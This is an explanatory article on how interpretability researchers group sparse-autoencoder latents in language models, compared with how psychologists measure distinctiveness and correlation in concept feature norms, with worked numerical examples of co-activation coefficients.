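# Identifying functionally integrated feature groups in language models

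## What it means for features to belong together

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Inside the network, the text becomes long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. They usually start by breaking them into features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents internally, such as that the text is in French, that the last noun was plural, or that the next word should be "during". Researchers can now extract millions of candidate features from a single model. Almost anything a model does involves many features at once, so the next problem is to decide which ones belong together, and researchers use "together" in several different senses.

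### Activations, directions and superposition

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running sum, the residual stream. The numbers at any of these points are the model's activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) analyzes Pythia-70M, a small open model whose residual stream has 512 numbers per token.

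It would be convenient if each number tracked one feature. Often it does not: many single units respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such units polysemantic. The more common working assumption, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out in *Toy Models of Superposition*, is that a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across all the numbers at once. When the feature is present, the activation contains some multiple of its pattern. Written out,

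$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

where $x$ is the activation vector, $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ how strongly that feature is present, and $b$ a constant offset. The familiar illustration comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more features than that by letting the features' directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, because an active feature also looks like a slight activation of the features it overlaps with. Interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning absent from most tokens.

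*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, storing two features, each either 0 or 1, in the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means the first feature is present, and a negative $h$ means the second is. The scheme fails when both are present, because they cancel and $h$ is 0, the same as when neither is present. If each feature appears independently on 1% of tokens, this happens on one token in ten thousand. If the two features usually appear together, the scheme is useless. How a model can store features therefore depends on which ones co-occur.

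### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Nobody knows the directions $d_i$ in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to estimate them from a large sample of activations. Its encoder turns the activation into a much longer list of numbers $z$, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

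The function $\sigma$ sets low values to zero. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of $z$, so every active entry increases the loss, and $\lambda$ sets by how much. Together they push the SAE to rebuild each activation from a few of the many thousands of entries. Cunningham and colleagues also fixed the length of the learned directions, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the directions to compensate. Later designs vary these choices. For example, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold that training adjusts for each entry, and penalises the number of active entries instead of their total size.

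Each entry of $z$ is a latent. It has an activation on every token and a direction, its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, that it writes into the reconstruction. Many papers call latents "features", which is convenient but assumes too much. A latent is a unit of the SAE, and whether it matches anything the model itself uses is an open question each time. The number of latents doesn't answer it. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary for the model Claude 3 Sonnet in which about 12 million latents were live out of 34 million, a total chosen by the researchers who trained it.

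While an SAE describes a layer's activations, a transcoder describes the computation an MLP performs. It has the same encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty as an SAE, but it is trained to reproduce the MLP's output $y$ from the MLP's input $x$, so the error term becomes $\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2$. Each latent therefore represents a small step of computation, in which a pattern in the input leads to a contribution to the output. In the cross-layer version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built for *Circuit Tracing*, a latent takes its input from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The replacement is approximate, and when their largest cross-layer transcoder replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of a varied set of prompts.

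### Why one latent is often too small a unit

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and looked for the "say *during*" latent that one would expect to be active on all twelve. They found none. Every candidate fired on only some of the prompts, and latents became less general as the transcoder got larger. Cunningham and colleagues had seen the same thing on a smaller scale. They found a latent that responds only to apostrophes, and only to some of them, with separate latents for the ones in "we'll" and "don't".

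The sparsity penalty partly explains this. Suppose two properties often occur together. When both are present, two general latents, one for each property, use two activations, while one specialised latent for the combination uses only one. Training therefore favours specialised latents. Sometimes a specialised latent also takes over cases from a general one, which then no longer activates on them. This produces oddities such as a latent for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. The same splitting probably complicated the circuit diagrams in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), where the SAEs seem to have divided features that should have counted as one.

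Concepts can also spread over layers. Whatever one layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, so SAEs trained on separate layers can each learn the same direction. Shi and colleagues mention a seven-step chain of such repeats that cross-layer latents collapsed into the first layer. In other cases, later layers add something new. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) grouped latents from all layers of Gemma 2 2B into clusters for concepts such as China and relations such as "capital city of". These clusters captured the concepts and relations more fully than single latents did.

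Any list of the latents that make up a concept such as "shovel" is partly specific to one context. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) shows this by adding adjectives to nouns. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if the concept were just a list of latents, adding "yellow" to the prompt should add latents and keep the ones that were active for "shovel". This held in toy data with known features when the SAEs were wide enough. In real models, adding adjectives switched off a substantial part of the noun's latents, even though the comparison covered only the noun's own tokens.

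### Four criteria for a group

If latents are often fragments, researchers need a rule for grouping them. They use four, referred to here as co-firing, similarity, shared role and joint effect.

Co-firing is the easiest to measure, since it only takes a record of which latents are active on which tokens. Deng and colleagues linked latents in neighbouring layers whose activations rose and fell together over the tokens of a prompt, and took the connected clusters as their groups. But co-firing alone is weak evidence of shared function. A latent for legal vocabulary and a latent for numbered clauses will both be active throughout a contract because contracts contain both, even if the model uses them for unrelated purposes. Deng and colleagues therefore also intervened on their clusters. When they switched off the China cluster and turned up the Nigeria cluster, the model answered a question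 about China's capital with "Abuja". This is good evidence that the cluster as a whole matters, but it doesn't show whether the effects of changing each latent separately would add up to the same result.

Similarity can mean that latents have nearly parallel directions, or that they respond to similar text. Both measures have known weaknesses. Cao, Do and Thai (2026) argue in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* that directions from SAEs at different layers are hard to compare because each SAE learned to reconstruct a different set of activations, so they compare the contexts in which two latents fire most strongly. Written descriptions of latents are a poor substitute for either measure. Deng and colleagues found that none of their clusters from prompts about Spain contained a latent whose automatic description mentioned Spain.

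Features can be correctly grouped by similarity even when the model makes little use of what they represent. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that had 593 latents near one direction along which activations varied a great deal. Judged by similarity, these latents form a large and obvious family, but replacing the values along that direction with values from other text barely changed the model's output at positions after the first token.

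Latents share a role when they contribute the same thing to a computation. Ameisen and colleagues had their 18-layer model complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three latents were active on "Digital", each responding to different spellings and contexts of the word. Only the initial D mattered for this task, and all three latents fed the same later latents, so the researchers merged them into one unit, called a supernode. They might have had to keep the three separate on a prompt where capitalisation mattered.

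Similarity between latents is easily confused with a shared functional role. Cao and colleagues set out to approximate an ideal distance that is small when two latents play "similar semantic or functional roles", as if the two kinds of role were the same. They then describe latents that are repeatedly clustered together as having the same functional role. But the distance they compute depends on where latents fire, and latents that fire in the same places can still push the output in different ways. The inference from clustering to shared role may usually be right, but it needs a separate check.

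Latents can belong together by joint effect, meaning that their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The interaction is the amount by which the combined effect exceeds or falls short of that sum. Interactions are possible even though an SAE's decoder simply sums the latents' contributions. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, point out that the decoder's output then goes through the rest of the model, where contributions can strengthen or suppress one another. They measured a typical shortfall above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour they tried, though it was often small.

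Larger interactions do occur. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports one in GPT-2 small, an older model, among attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) rather than latents. Eleven heads, some of them backups for the others, help the model pick the right name to finish a sentence. Removing all eleven together lowers the model's margin for the right name by 1.30, while the drops from removing them one at a time sum to 0.67. For a random set of eleven heads, the joint effect was roughly the sum of the individual effects.

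No agreed definition covers all four of these. Deng and colleagues write of components and modules, Cao and colleagues of modular feature groups, and Ameisen and colleagues of supernodes, and each term comes with its own procedure. Even a single feature is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues could not find a satisfactory definition, and thought it better not to settle on one too early.

The phrase "functionally integrated" fits joint effect most closely, because parts are integrated when what one contributes depends on the others. Shared role fits partly. Latents with the same role serve the same computation, which covers "functionally", but they may be interchangeable, like the three for "Digital", and interchangeable parts need not depend on each other. Co-firing and similarity are better treated as ways of finding candidates.

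### An example with six latents

The differences are easiest to see with invented numbers. In this example, six latents, A to F, are each on (1) for 100 of 1,000 tokens and off (0) for the rest. Four outputs, P, Q, R and S, are a model's scores for four possible next words.

A and B are always on together. A adds 1 to P, and B adds 1 to Q. C and D are never on together, and each adds 1 to R. E and F are on independently of each other, so they are both on for about 10 tokens. Neither adds anything alone, but together they add 2 to S. Every other pair is also on together about as often as expected by chance.

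We can still choose the directions, so let A and C be nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.9 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle), and put every other pair at right angles. Nearly parallel latents can affect different outputs because a later layer can easily separate them. For example, let A be the vector (1, 0) and C the vector (0.9, 0.436). If P is the first coordinate minus 2.064 times the second, A gives it a value of 1 and C gives it 0. If R is 2.294 times the second coordinate, A gives it 0 and C gives it 1.

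The interaction of a pair is the effect of both minus the effect of each alone, with effects summed over all four outputs:

| Pair | Tokens with both on | Cosine | First alone | Second alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 0 | 1 (on P) | 1 (on Q) | 2 | 0 |
| A and C | 10 | 0.9 | 1 (on P) | 1 (on R) | 2 | 0 |
| C and D | 0 | 0 | 1 (on R) | 1 (on R) | 2 | 0 |
| E and F | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 (on S) | 2 |

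A and B belong together by co-firing, A and C by similarity, C and D by shared role, and E and F by joint effect. The figure for C and D together comes from switching both on by hand, because no ordinary text activates both at once.

S can behave as it does if it receives $\max(0,\ 2E + 2F - 2)$, which is 0 when only one of E and F is on and 2 when both are. Someone who judged roles by the wiring, rather than by what each latent does alone, would say that E and F also share a role because they feed the same unit. A pair can therefore meet both criteria, a shared role and an interaction, but C and D share a role without interacting.

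The result also depends on which features are on before any are removed. On a token where E and F are both on, removing either one or both causes the same loss of 2, so the separate losses add up to more than the joint loss. With the heads in GPT-2, the separate losses added up to less than the joint loss, because a backup head can compensate for a missing one until it is removed too. On most tokens where E is on, F is off, and removing E changes nothing. A researcher who tested E alone on a handful of tokens would probably conclude that it has no effect.

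## How psychologists measure distinctiveness and co-occurrence

Psychologists have faced a similar grouping problem since the 1970s, with concepts such as "robin" in place of prompts and properties such as "has wings" in place of latents. They ask people to write down what is true of a robin or a hammer, then count how many concepts share each property and which properties occur together. Psychologists call the entries semantic features, but "listed properties" is a safer name because an entry on someone's list need not correspond to any unit in that person's mind.

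### Collecting feature norms

The counts come from feature norms, which are tables of concepts, the properties people list for them, and the number of people who listed each property. McRae, Seidenberg and de Sa (1997), in *On the Nature and Scope of Featural Representations of Word Meaning*, gave each of 300 students a form with 20 nouns and space for ten properties under each. The instructions asked for the thing's physical properties (how it looks, sounds, smells, feels and tastes), its uses, and facts such as where it comes from. Thirty students described each of 190 concepts, and they listed 9.6 properties per concept on average.

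Raw answers like these need a lot of tidying. The researchers counted "used for transport" and "people use it for transportation" as one property, and split "has four wheels" into "has wheels" and "has four wheels". They then kept a property for a concept only if its production frequency, the number of students who listed it for that concept, was at least 5 out of 30. This cutoff removes slips and private associations, but it also removes many other properties. Of the 9,618 different properties the students produced, 1,242 remained. These are the properties that come readily to mind. *Salient semantics* points out that philosophers usually look for something different, the properties a thing must have for the concept to apply.

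The McRae norms, published in 2005, extended the method to 541 concepts and about 725 participants, and became the standard for later sets. *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* (Devereux, Tyler and colleagues, 2013) covers 638 concepts, including 415 from the McRae norms, and 123 people typed their answers online. As in the McRae norms, 30 people described each concept, but the CSLB set keeps every property that at least two of them listed, so users can choose their own cutoff.

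The choice of concepts also affects which features look distinctive. In the McRae norms the dandelion is the only flower, so "is a flower" looks unique to dandelions. Devereux and colleagues added buttercups, daisies and other flowers, and tried to make sure all the other concepts had a close relative too.

Some later sets use pictures instead of words. Hovhannisyan, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *The visual and semantic features that predict object memory*, showed people 995 pictures and asked for five properties of each. But people don't always describe the object a picture is meant to show. Antal and de Almeida (2026), in *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects*, point out that the picture for "toy basket" showed a basket overflowing with toys, and that people mostly described the toys. Their set uses plain line drawings of 260 objects,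 and 100 people listed three properties for each.

### Distinctiveness, cue validity and correlation

Let $F_{cp}$ be the production frequency of property $p$ for concept $c$, and let $n_p$ be the number of concepts that have the property. Then

$$\text{distinctiveness}(p) = \frac{1}{n_p}, \qquad \text{cue validity}(c, p) = \frac{F_{cp}}{\sum_{k} F_{kp}}$$

where the sum runs over all concepts $k$. Distinctiveness ignores how many people listed the property. Cue validity takes this into account, and estimates how likely the concept is to be $c$ when all we know is that someone mentioned $p$. Suppose 20 people list wings for a robin, 15 for a sparrow and 5 for a penguin, and nobody lists them for anything else. The distinctiveness of wings is 1/3, but their cue validity is 0.5 for the robin and only 0.125 for the penguin.

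To measure co-occurrence, researchers take two properties and compute the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between their columns in the table, across all concepts. A small invented table with 1 for "has the property" and 0 for "lacks it" is enough to show how this works:

| | Has wings | Flies | Has a red breast | Has a handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sparrow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
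| Penguin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hammer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Saw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Distinctiveness** | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| **Correlation with "has wings"** | 1 | 0.71 | 0.45 | −0.71 |

With entries of 0 and 1, the correlation needs only four counts. Two concepts have wings and fly, one has wings only, none flies without wings, and three do neither. Three concepts have wings and three lack them, while two fly and four do not, so

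$$r = \frac{2 \times 3 - 1 \times 0}{\sqrt{3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 4}} = \frac{6}{\sqrt{72}} \approx 0.71$$

Wings and handles have an equally strong negative correlation only because the table is so small. If we add 184 concepts that have none of the four properties, for a total of 190, the correlation between wings and flying rises to 0.81, and the one between wings and handles shrinks to −0.01. Nearly every entry in real norms is also 0, so their correlations depend mostly on the properties concepts have and hardly at all on those they lack. McRae and colleagues think people probably also learn mostly from the properties things have, since knowing that a cat has no handle teaches them little about cats.

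Researchers leave rare properties out of the correlations because any two properties unique to the same concept correlate perfectly, on the evidence of that concept alone. For example, if people also listed "appears on Christmas cards" for the robin alone, it would correlate perfectly with "has a red breast". McRae and colleagues therefore used only the properties that at least three concepts had. This left 240 of the 1,242, among which they found 1,190 reliably correlated pairs. In the table above, only "has wings" would meet the three-concept minimum, so the table's 0.71 only illustrates the arithmetic.

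Psychologists average these figures to measure whole concepts. A concept's mean distinctiveness is the average distinctiveness of its properties. Its correlational strength is the average correlation between its properties, counting only the pairs that correlate significantly.

Distinctiveness and correlational strength both depend on the norms used. For the 415 concepts that appear in both large sets, with a cutoff of 5 in each, Devereux and colleagues found a mean distinctiveness of 0.35 in the McRae norms and 0.26 in their own. They had added more closely related concepts, which probably explains part of the drop. Concepts with distinctive properties in one set also tended to have them in the other, with a correlation of 0.63. For correlational strength, the correlation between the sets was only 0.36, so they share about 13% of their variation on this measure. That is low for two measurements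 of the same thing, although Devereux and colleagues call the measures highly correlated. A result that depends on correlational strength might well change with the norms.

### The conceptual structure account

The psychologists Lorraine Tyler and Helen Moss based a theory of meaning, the conceptual structure account, on these statistics. In this theory, a concept is a pattern over many properties, and the mind has no separate stores for animals and tools. Properties that often occur together strengthen one another, so they come to mind quickly and are hard to lose.

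Animals share many such properties (they have eyes, they move, they breathe), but an animal's distinctive properties, such as a tiger's stripes, are only weakly correlated with the rest. Tools share fewer properties, but their distinctive parts are correlated with distinctive uses, as a saw's teeth are with sawing. If this is right, a person with brain damage should forget that a tiger has stripes before forgetting that it has eyes, and healthy people should be slow to confirm the distinctive properties of living things in particular.

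The norms support part of this account. McRae and colleagues found about as many properties per concept for living things (16.5) as for artifacts (15.0), but living things had an average of 33 correlated pairs of properties, compared with 14 for artifacts.

Taylor and colleagues later added a measure of whether a concept's distinctive properties are well connected. For each concept, they plot its properties by distinctiveness and by how strongly each correlates with other properties, then take the slope of a line fitted to the points. In 2012 they reported that people name an object more quickly when its distinctive properties are relatively well correlated, and that shared properties help people decide whether it is a living thing.

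McRae and colleagues tested the effect of correlation on speed more directly. Twenty students saw the name of a concept for 400 milliseconds, then a property, and pressed a key to show whether the property was reasonably true of the concept. The researchers paired each of 37 properties with two concepts, one that had many of the properties correlated with it and one that had few. For example, "hunted by people" correlates with 16 other properties in the norms, and a deer has 11 of these while a duck has 4. Across the pairs, people had listed the property about equally often for both kinds of concept. The students took 820 milliseconds and made errors on 4.3% of trials when the concept had many of the correlated properties, compared with 912 milliseconds and 13% when it had few.

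Typicality doesn't seem to explain the difference in speed, although the concepts in the faster group were somewhat more typical of their categories. Correlation still accounted for 20% of the remaining variation in speed after the researchers controlled for typicality and seven other variables. When a different group of people rated how typical each property was, without time pressure, correlation did not reliably predict their answers.

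A second experiment by McRae and colleagues measured priming, which is how much reading one word helps a person process the next. Forty-eight students read a word such as "lamp" and then answered a question about another, such as whether a chandelier is an object. They took 760 milliseconds to answer after a similar word and 807 after a dissimilar one.

For living things, the size of this benefit depended on how similar the two concepts were in their correlated pairs, which explained 25% of the variation that individual properties did not explain. For artifacts, the pairs explained less than 1%, while individual properties explained 15%. The experiment also tested the rule about rare properties. The 25% figure for living things fell only to 23% when the researchers included properties found in only two concepts, but it fell to 4% when they also included properties found in just one.

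Correlated properties seem to speed people up, at least in quick tasks, as the conceptual structure account predicts. The account's prediction about distinctive properties has less support. In two verification experiments published in 2006, distinctive properties had an advantage for both living things and artifacts.

Evidence on memory is harder to reconcile. In *Context and semantic object properties interact to support recognition memory*, Pandya, Nicholls and colleagues (2024) had 102 people rate how well objects fitted into scenes, then gave them a surprise test that mixed the 109 objects each had seen with 109 new ones. People recognised an object more often if its properties were distinctive and less often if those properties were highly correlated.

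Hovhannisyan and colleagues had found the reverse with 456 people, who judged whether objects were living and took the test a day later. Their participants recognised more of the objects with correlated properties and fewer of those with distinctive ones. But they also more often claimed to remember objects with correlated properties that they had never seen, so some of the apparent memory may have been a tendency to answer "old". Correcting for this removed both effects when the test used pictures, but not when it used words. False recognition is less of a concern in Pandya and colleagues' study, where participants falsely recognised 6% of new objects, compared with 27% and 44% in the two tests by Hovhannisyan and colleagues.

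Pandya and colleagues excluded properties found in only one or two concepts from all their statistics, including distinctiveness, so no property could have a distinctiveness score above 1/3. A robin's red breast, for example, would not have counted. Their result is therefore about moderately distinctive properties and may not extend to unique ones. The two groups do agree that people recognise an object more often when its more distinctive properties are also relatively well correlated.

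### Properties held together by explanations

A correlation of 0.71 between wings and flying doesn't explain why the two go together. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that explanations hold a concept together, and that counting shared properties is not enough because any two things share endlessly many. A plum and a lawnmower, for example, both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, less than 10,001 kilograms, and so on. Murphy and Medin thought that people's theories about the world, including everyday ones such as the idea that birds use their wings to fly, determine which properties are worth counting.

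Some judgements need such knowledge. Lance Rips asked people whether a round object of a given size was more likely to be a pizza or a quarter. They tended to choose the pizza, because quarters are all made the same size and pizzas vary. McRae and colleagues found something similar in their data. The property lists for "cow" and "bull" overlap so little that the pair ranked 79th out of 88, but it ranked 25th in people's similarity ratings, presumably because everyone knows that they are the female and male of one animal. Across all the mammals, overlap in individual properties explained only 1% of the variation in rated similarity, compared with 15% to 19% for birds, fruit and vegetables.

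If explanations hold concepts together, a property should matter more when more depends on it. Psychologists call this centrality. One way to measure it is to change a property and ask people how well the object still fits the concept. McRae and colleagues describe Medin and Shoben's finding that people rate a square cantaloupe as a better example of a cantaloupe than a square basketball is of a basketball. Both are normally round, but a basketball needs to be round to roll and bounce.

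Steven Sloman, Bradley Love and Woo-kyoung Ahn developed this into a more general method in 1998. They asked how easily people could imagine, for example, a robin that lacked a certain property but was otherwise a normal robin. They also had people judge how strongly each property depends on each of the others, and computed centrality from these judgements by repeating the step

$$c_i^{(t+1)} = \sum_j d_{ij}\, c_j^{(t)}$$

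Here $c_i^{(t)}$ is the centrality of property $i$ after $t$ rounds, and $d_{ij}$ is how strongly property $j$ depends on property $i$. A property becomes central if other central properties depend on it. For example, a robin can reach high branches because it flies, and it flies because it has wings. If each dependency has strength 1 and all three properties start at 1, reaching high branches drops to 0 in the first round because nothing depends on it. Flying drops to 0 in the second, which leaves wings as the most central. Real judgements contain loops, which keep the values from all falling to 0. Sloman and colleagues found that people had more trouble imagining an object without a property if much else depended on it.

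Unlike correlation, dependence has a direction. Flying depends on wings much more than wings depend on flying, but the correlation between them is 0.71 in either order. Exceptions also affect the two measures differently. In the table of six concepts, the correlation between wings and flying would be 1 without the penguin, but including the penguin doesn't make a robin's flight any less dependent on its wings.

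The rival views may still overlap. McRae and colleagues suggest that a property could be central partly because it correlates with many others, so changing it affects them all. They also think that correlations govern the fast recognition of everyday words, while explanations guide judgments when people have time to reason. Their results fit this division, since correlation predicted quick responses but not unhurried ratings.

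Only experiments that vary several properties at once can show whether those properties influence a judgement jointly. When experimenters did this with three sets of properties, the effects on how people categorised things added up for artifacts but interacted for plants and animals.

### Properties people leave unlisted

When people list the properties of things, they leave out informative ones as well as the endless trivial ones that Murphy and Medin's plum and lawnmower share. Most people list a long neck for giraffes and swans and for little else, but when asked, most agree that a duck, a beer bottle and a cello also have long necks. The distinctiveness of a long neck would be 1/2 based on the lists alone, but it is 1/5 with these three added.

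The example comes from *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (Suresh, Mukherjee et al., 2025), which tried to fill in all such gaps in a set of norms called NOVA. Fifty people listed properties for the 786 concepts, and the researchers kept a random sample of about 8,200. Checking every concept against every property takes more than 6 million judgements, so they used language models. Flan-T5 XXL judged each pair that no participant had listed, and GPT-4o, a stronger model, rechecked the pairs that Flan-T5 XXL had accepted. The method agreed closely with people on 6,122 pairs for which all the human judges had given the same answer.

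After this step, the average concept had about 700 properties instead of 20. The share of properties that belonged to a single concept fell from 78% to 5%, so most properties with a distinctiveness of 1 had that value because nobody had thought to mention them for any other concept.

The added properties carry information about similarity. Suresh and colleagues picked 1,424 sets of three concepts on which the original and filled-in norms disagreed. In the original norms, for example, an accordion was closer to a geyser than to a flute. They then asked 31 people which of two concepts in each set was more similar to the third, and the majority agreed with the filled-in norms 86% of the time. Because the sets were chosen for disagreement, that figure would be a poor guide to how much the filling-in helps on ordinary comparisons.

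The original lists also came from unusually few people. Each of the 50 participants saw at most 75 concepts, so on average no more than five people saw each concept, compared with 30 in the older norms. Lists from more people would have closed some of the gaps without a model. Some of the 700 properties are also probably false. If the models wrongly accepted just 1% of the untrue concept-property pairs, each concept would gain about 75 false properties. The error rate may be higher for pairs that people disagree about, which the researchers left out of their check.

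## Grouping features that fire together

The correlation between "has wings" and "flies" came from two columns of a table with one row per concept. Interpretability researchers build the same kind of table for a language model, with one column per latent and one row per token or stretch of text. An entry is 1 if the latent was active on that text. Two latents are co-active wherever both have a 1. Building such a table for millions of tokens can take little compute, so the hard part is using the co-activation counts to group the latents.

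### From activations to groups

Researchers first choose an activation threshold to exclude weak activations, which are often noise. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) counted a latent as active if its activation was above 1. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom used 1.5 for GPT-2 small. Activation scales can differ between SAEs, so a threshold that suits one may be too strict or too loose for another.

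Studies also differ in their window, the stretch of text within which two latents must both be active. Clarke and colleagues required the same token, while Li and colleagues used blocks of 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) counted the same latents over four kinds of window: the sentences, paragraphs, subchapters and chapters of a biology textbook.

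The researchers then count co-activations for every pair of latents and convert each count into a score that adjusts for how common the two latents are. The scores define a graph whose nodes are latents and whose link strengths are the scores. Almost every latent occasionally fires alongside hundreds of others, so most such graphs start as one large connected group. The last step is to divide the graph into smaller groups.

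There are several ways to divide the graph into groups. Clarke and colleagues deleted weak links, raising the minimum score until no connected group had more than 200 latents. Li and colleagues used spectral clustering, which divides the graph into a preset number of groups with as little link strength between them as possible. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, kept the top 1% of pairs and ran the Leiden algorithm, which searches for communities of nodes linked more strongly to one another than to the rest of the graph. After dropping communities of fewer than four latents, they had 814 groups from an SAE with about 65,000 latents.

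Some properties of the groups therefore come from the procedure. The size of the largest group in Clarke and colleagues' graphs and the number of groups in Li and colleagues' are settings, so they are not evidence about the model.

The same counting works between layers, and Deng and colleagues used it to build clusters from single prompts. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) links latents in adjacent layers across a whole dictionary, and many of these links connect copies of the same latent.

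### Four coefficients and a common latent

Let $n_i$ and $n_j$ be the numbers of windows in which two latents are active, $n_{ij}$ the number in which both are, and $N$ the total. The usual scores are

$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i + n_j - n_{ij}}, \qquad \text{Dice} = \frac{2\,n_{ij}}{n_i + n_j}, \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{n_{ij}}{\min(n_i, n_j)}$$

$$\phi = \frac{N n_{ij} - n_i n_j}{\sqrt{n_i (N - n_i)\, n_j (N - n_j)}}$$

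The Jaccard coefficient of two latents is the number of windows where both are active divided by the number where at least one is. The Dice coefficient gives higher values but ranks pairs in the same order. The overlap coefficient is the share of the rarer latent's windows in which the other latent is also active. Phi is the Pearson correlation between the two latents when each window is coded 1 if the latent is active and 0 if it is not, the same quantity that psychologists compute for listed properties. Phi is 0 when the latents are active together as often as expected by chance.

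Suppose a sample has 10,000 tokens. A latent for recipes is active on 100 of them and a latent for ovens on 80, with both active on 60. A latent for English text is active on 5,000 tokens, including all 100 of the recipe tokens. A latent for court rulings is active on 100 tokens, none of them in recipes.

| | Recipes and ovens | Recipes and English | Recipes and court rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens with both active | 60 | 100 | 0 |
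| Expected by chance | 0.8 | 50 | 1 |
| Jaccard | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Dice | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Overlap | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Phi | 0.67 | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The English latent is the recipe latent's closest partner by both raw count and overlap coefficient, with the highest possible score on the latter. Every recipe token here is English, but so is every token about weddings or football in an English corpus. Even a latent unrelated to language would have an overlap of about 0.5 with a latent active on half of all tokens. In a graph built from overlap, a few such frequently active latents would join hundreds of unrelated ones into a single group.

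Jaccard and phi avoid this problem, but both can give low scores to closely related latents when one is active much more often than the other. If one latent is active on 100 tokens and another on 5,000, phi cannot exceed 0.10, even if the common latent is active every time the rare one is. We would expect this pattern when the common latent represents a general concept and the rare one represents a special case of it.

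In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on vectors that each represented the abstract of a scientific paper. They found groups of latents that they call feature families. In each family, a "parent" latent is active on many abstracts and several "child" latents are active on fewer. The parent seems to represent a broader concept that the children share.

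Another remedy is to remove the common latents before counting. Winnicki and colleagues compared activations on the biology textbook with those on world history and geology textbooks, and kept latents characteristic of biology. In the resulting graph, latents from the same chapter lie close together. This is partly a result of the selection method, because concentration in particular chapters was one criterion for keeping a latent.

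Li and colleagues also tried a fifth score, the simple matching coefficient, which is the share of windows in which two latents are both on or both off. On single tokens, it is nearly useless for sparse latents. The recipe and court-ruling latents, for example, score 0.98 because both are off on nearly every token. Bhalla and colleagues used normalised mutual information, which measures how much knowing the state of one latent reduces uncertainty about the other. On the invented tokens, it is 0.50 for recipes and ovens and 0.04 for recipes and English, so in these cases it behaves much like Jaccard.

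### Wide windows pick out topics

Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents from The Pile, a collection of web pages, papers, code and other text, through Gemma 2 2B. They recorded which of about 16,000 latents in a middle layer were active in each 256-token block, using at most four blocks per document.

When set to produce two groups, spectral clustering put latents that were mostly active on code and mathematics in one and latents for English prose in the other. With three groups, the English latents split into a set for chat and parliamentary debate and a set for scientific papers. Li and colleagues call these groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain. They labelled the lobes by running another 10,000 documents through the model and noting, for each block, which lobe had the largest share of its latents active. The code and mathematics lobe appeared with all five coefficients, so it doesn't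 depend on the choice of coefficient.

A wide window makes the correction for chance more important. On average, a latent in this SAE is active on about 0.25% of tokens. If its activations were scattered at random, it would appear in 47% of the blocks. Two such latents that were unrelated would have a Jaccard coefficient of 0.31 over blocks, compared with about 0.001 over single tokens, while their phi would be 0 in both cases. Real activations come in bursts, which reduces this chance overlap, but phi's correction for chance may partly explain why it gave the groups that best matched the latents' directions.

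Li and colleagues measured that match in two ways. They clustered the latents a second time, using only the cosine similarities between their decoder directions, and computed how much the two sets of groups had in common. The result was 954 standard deviations above a baseline with shuffled group labels. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its direction, and it scored 74 standard deviations above a baseline with random directions.

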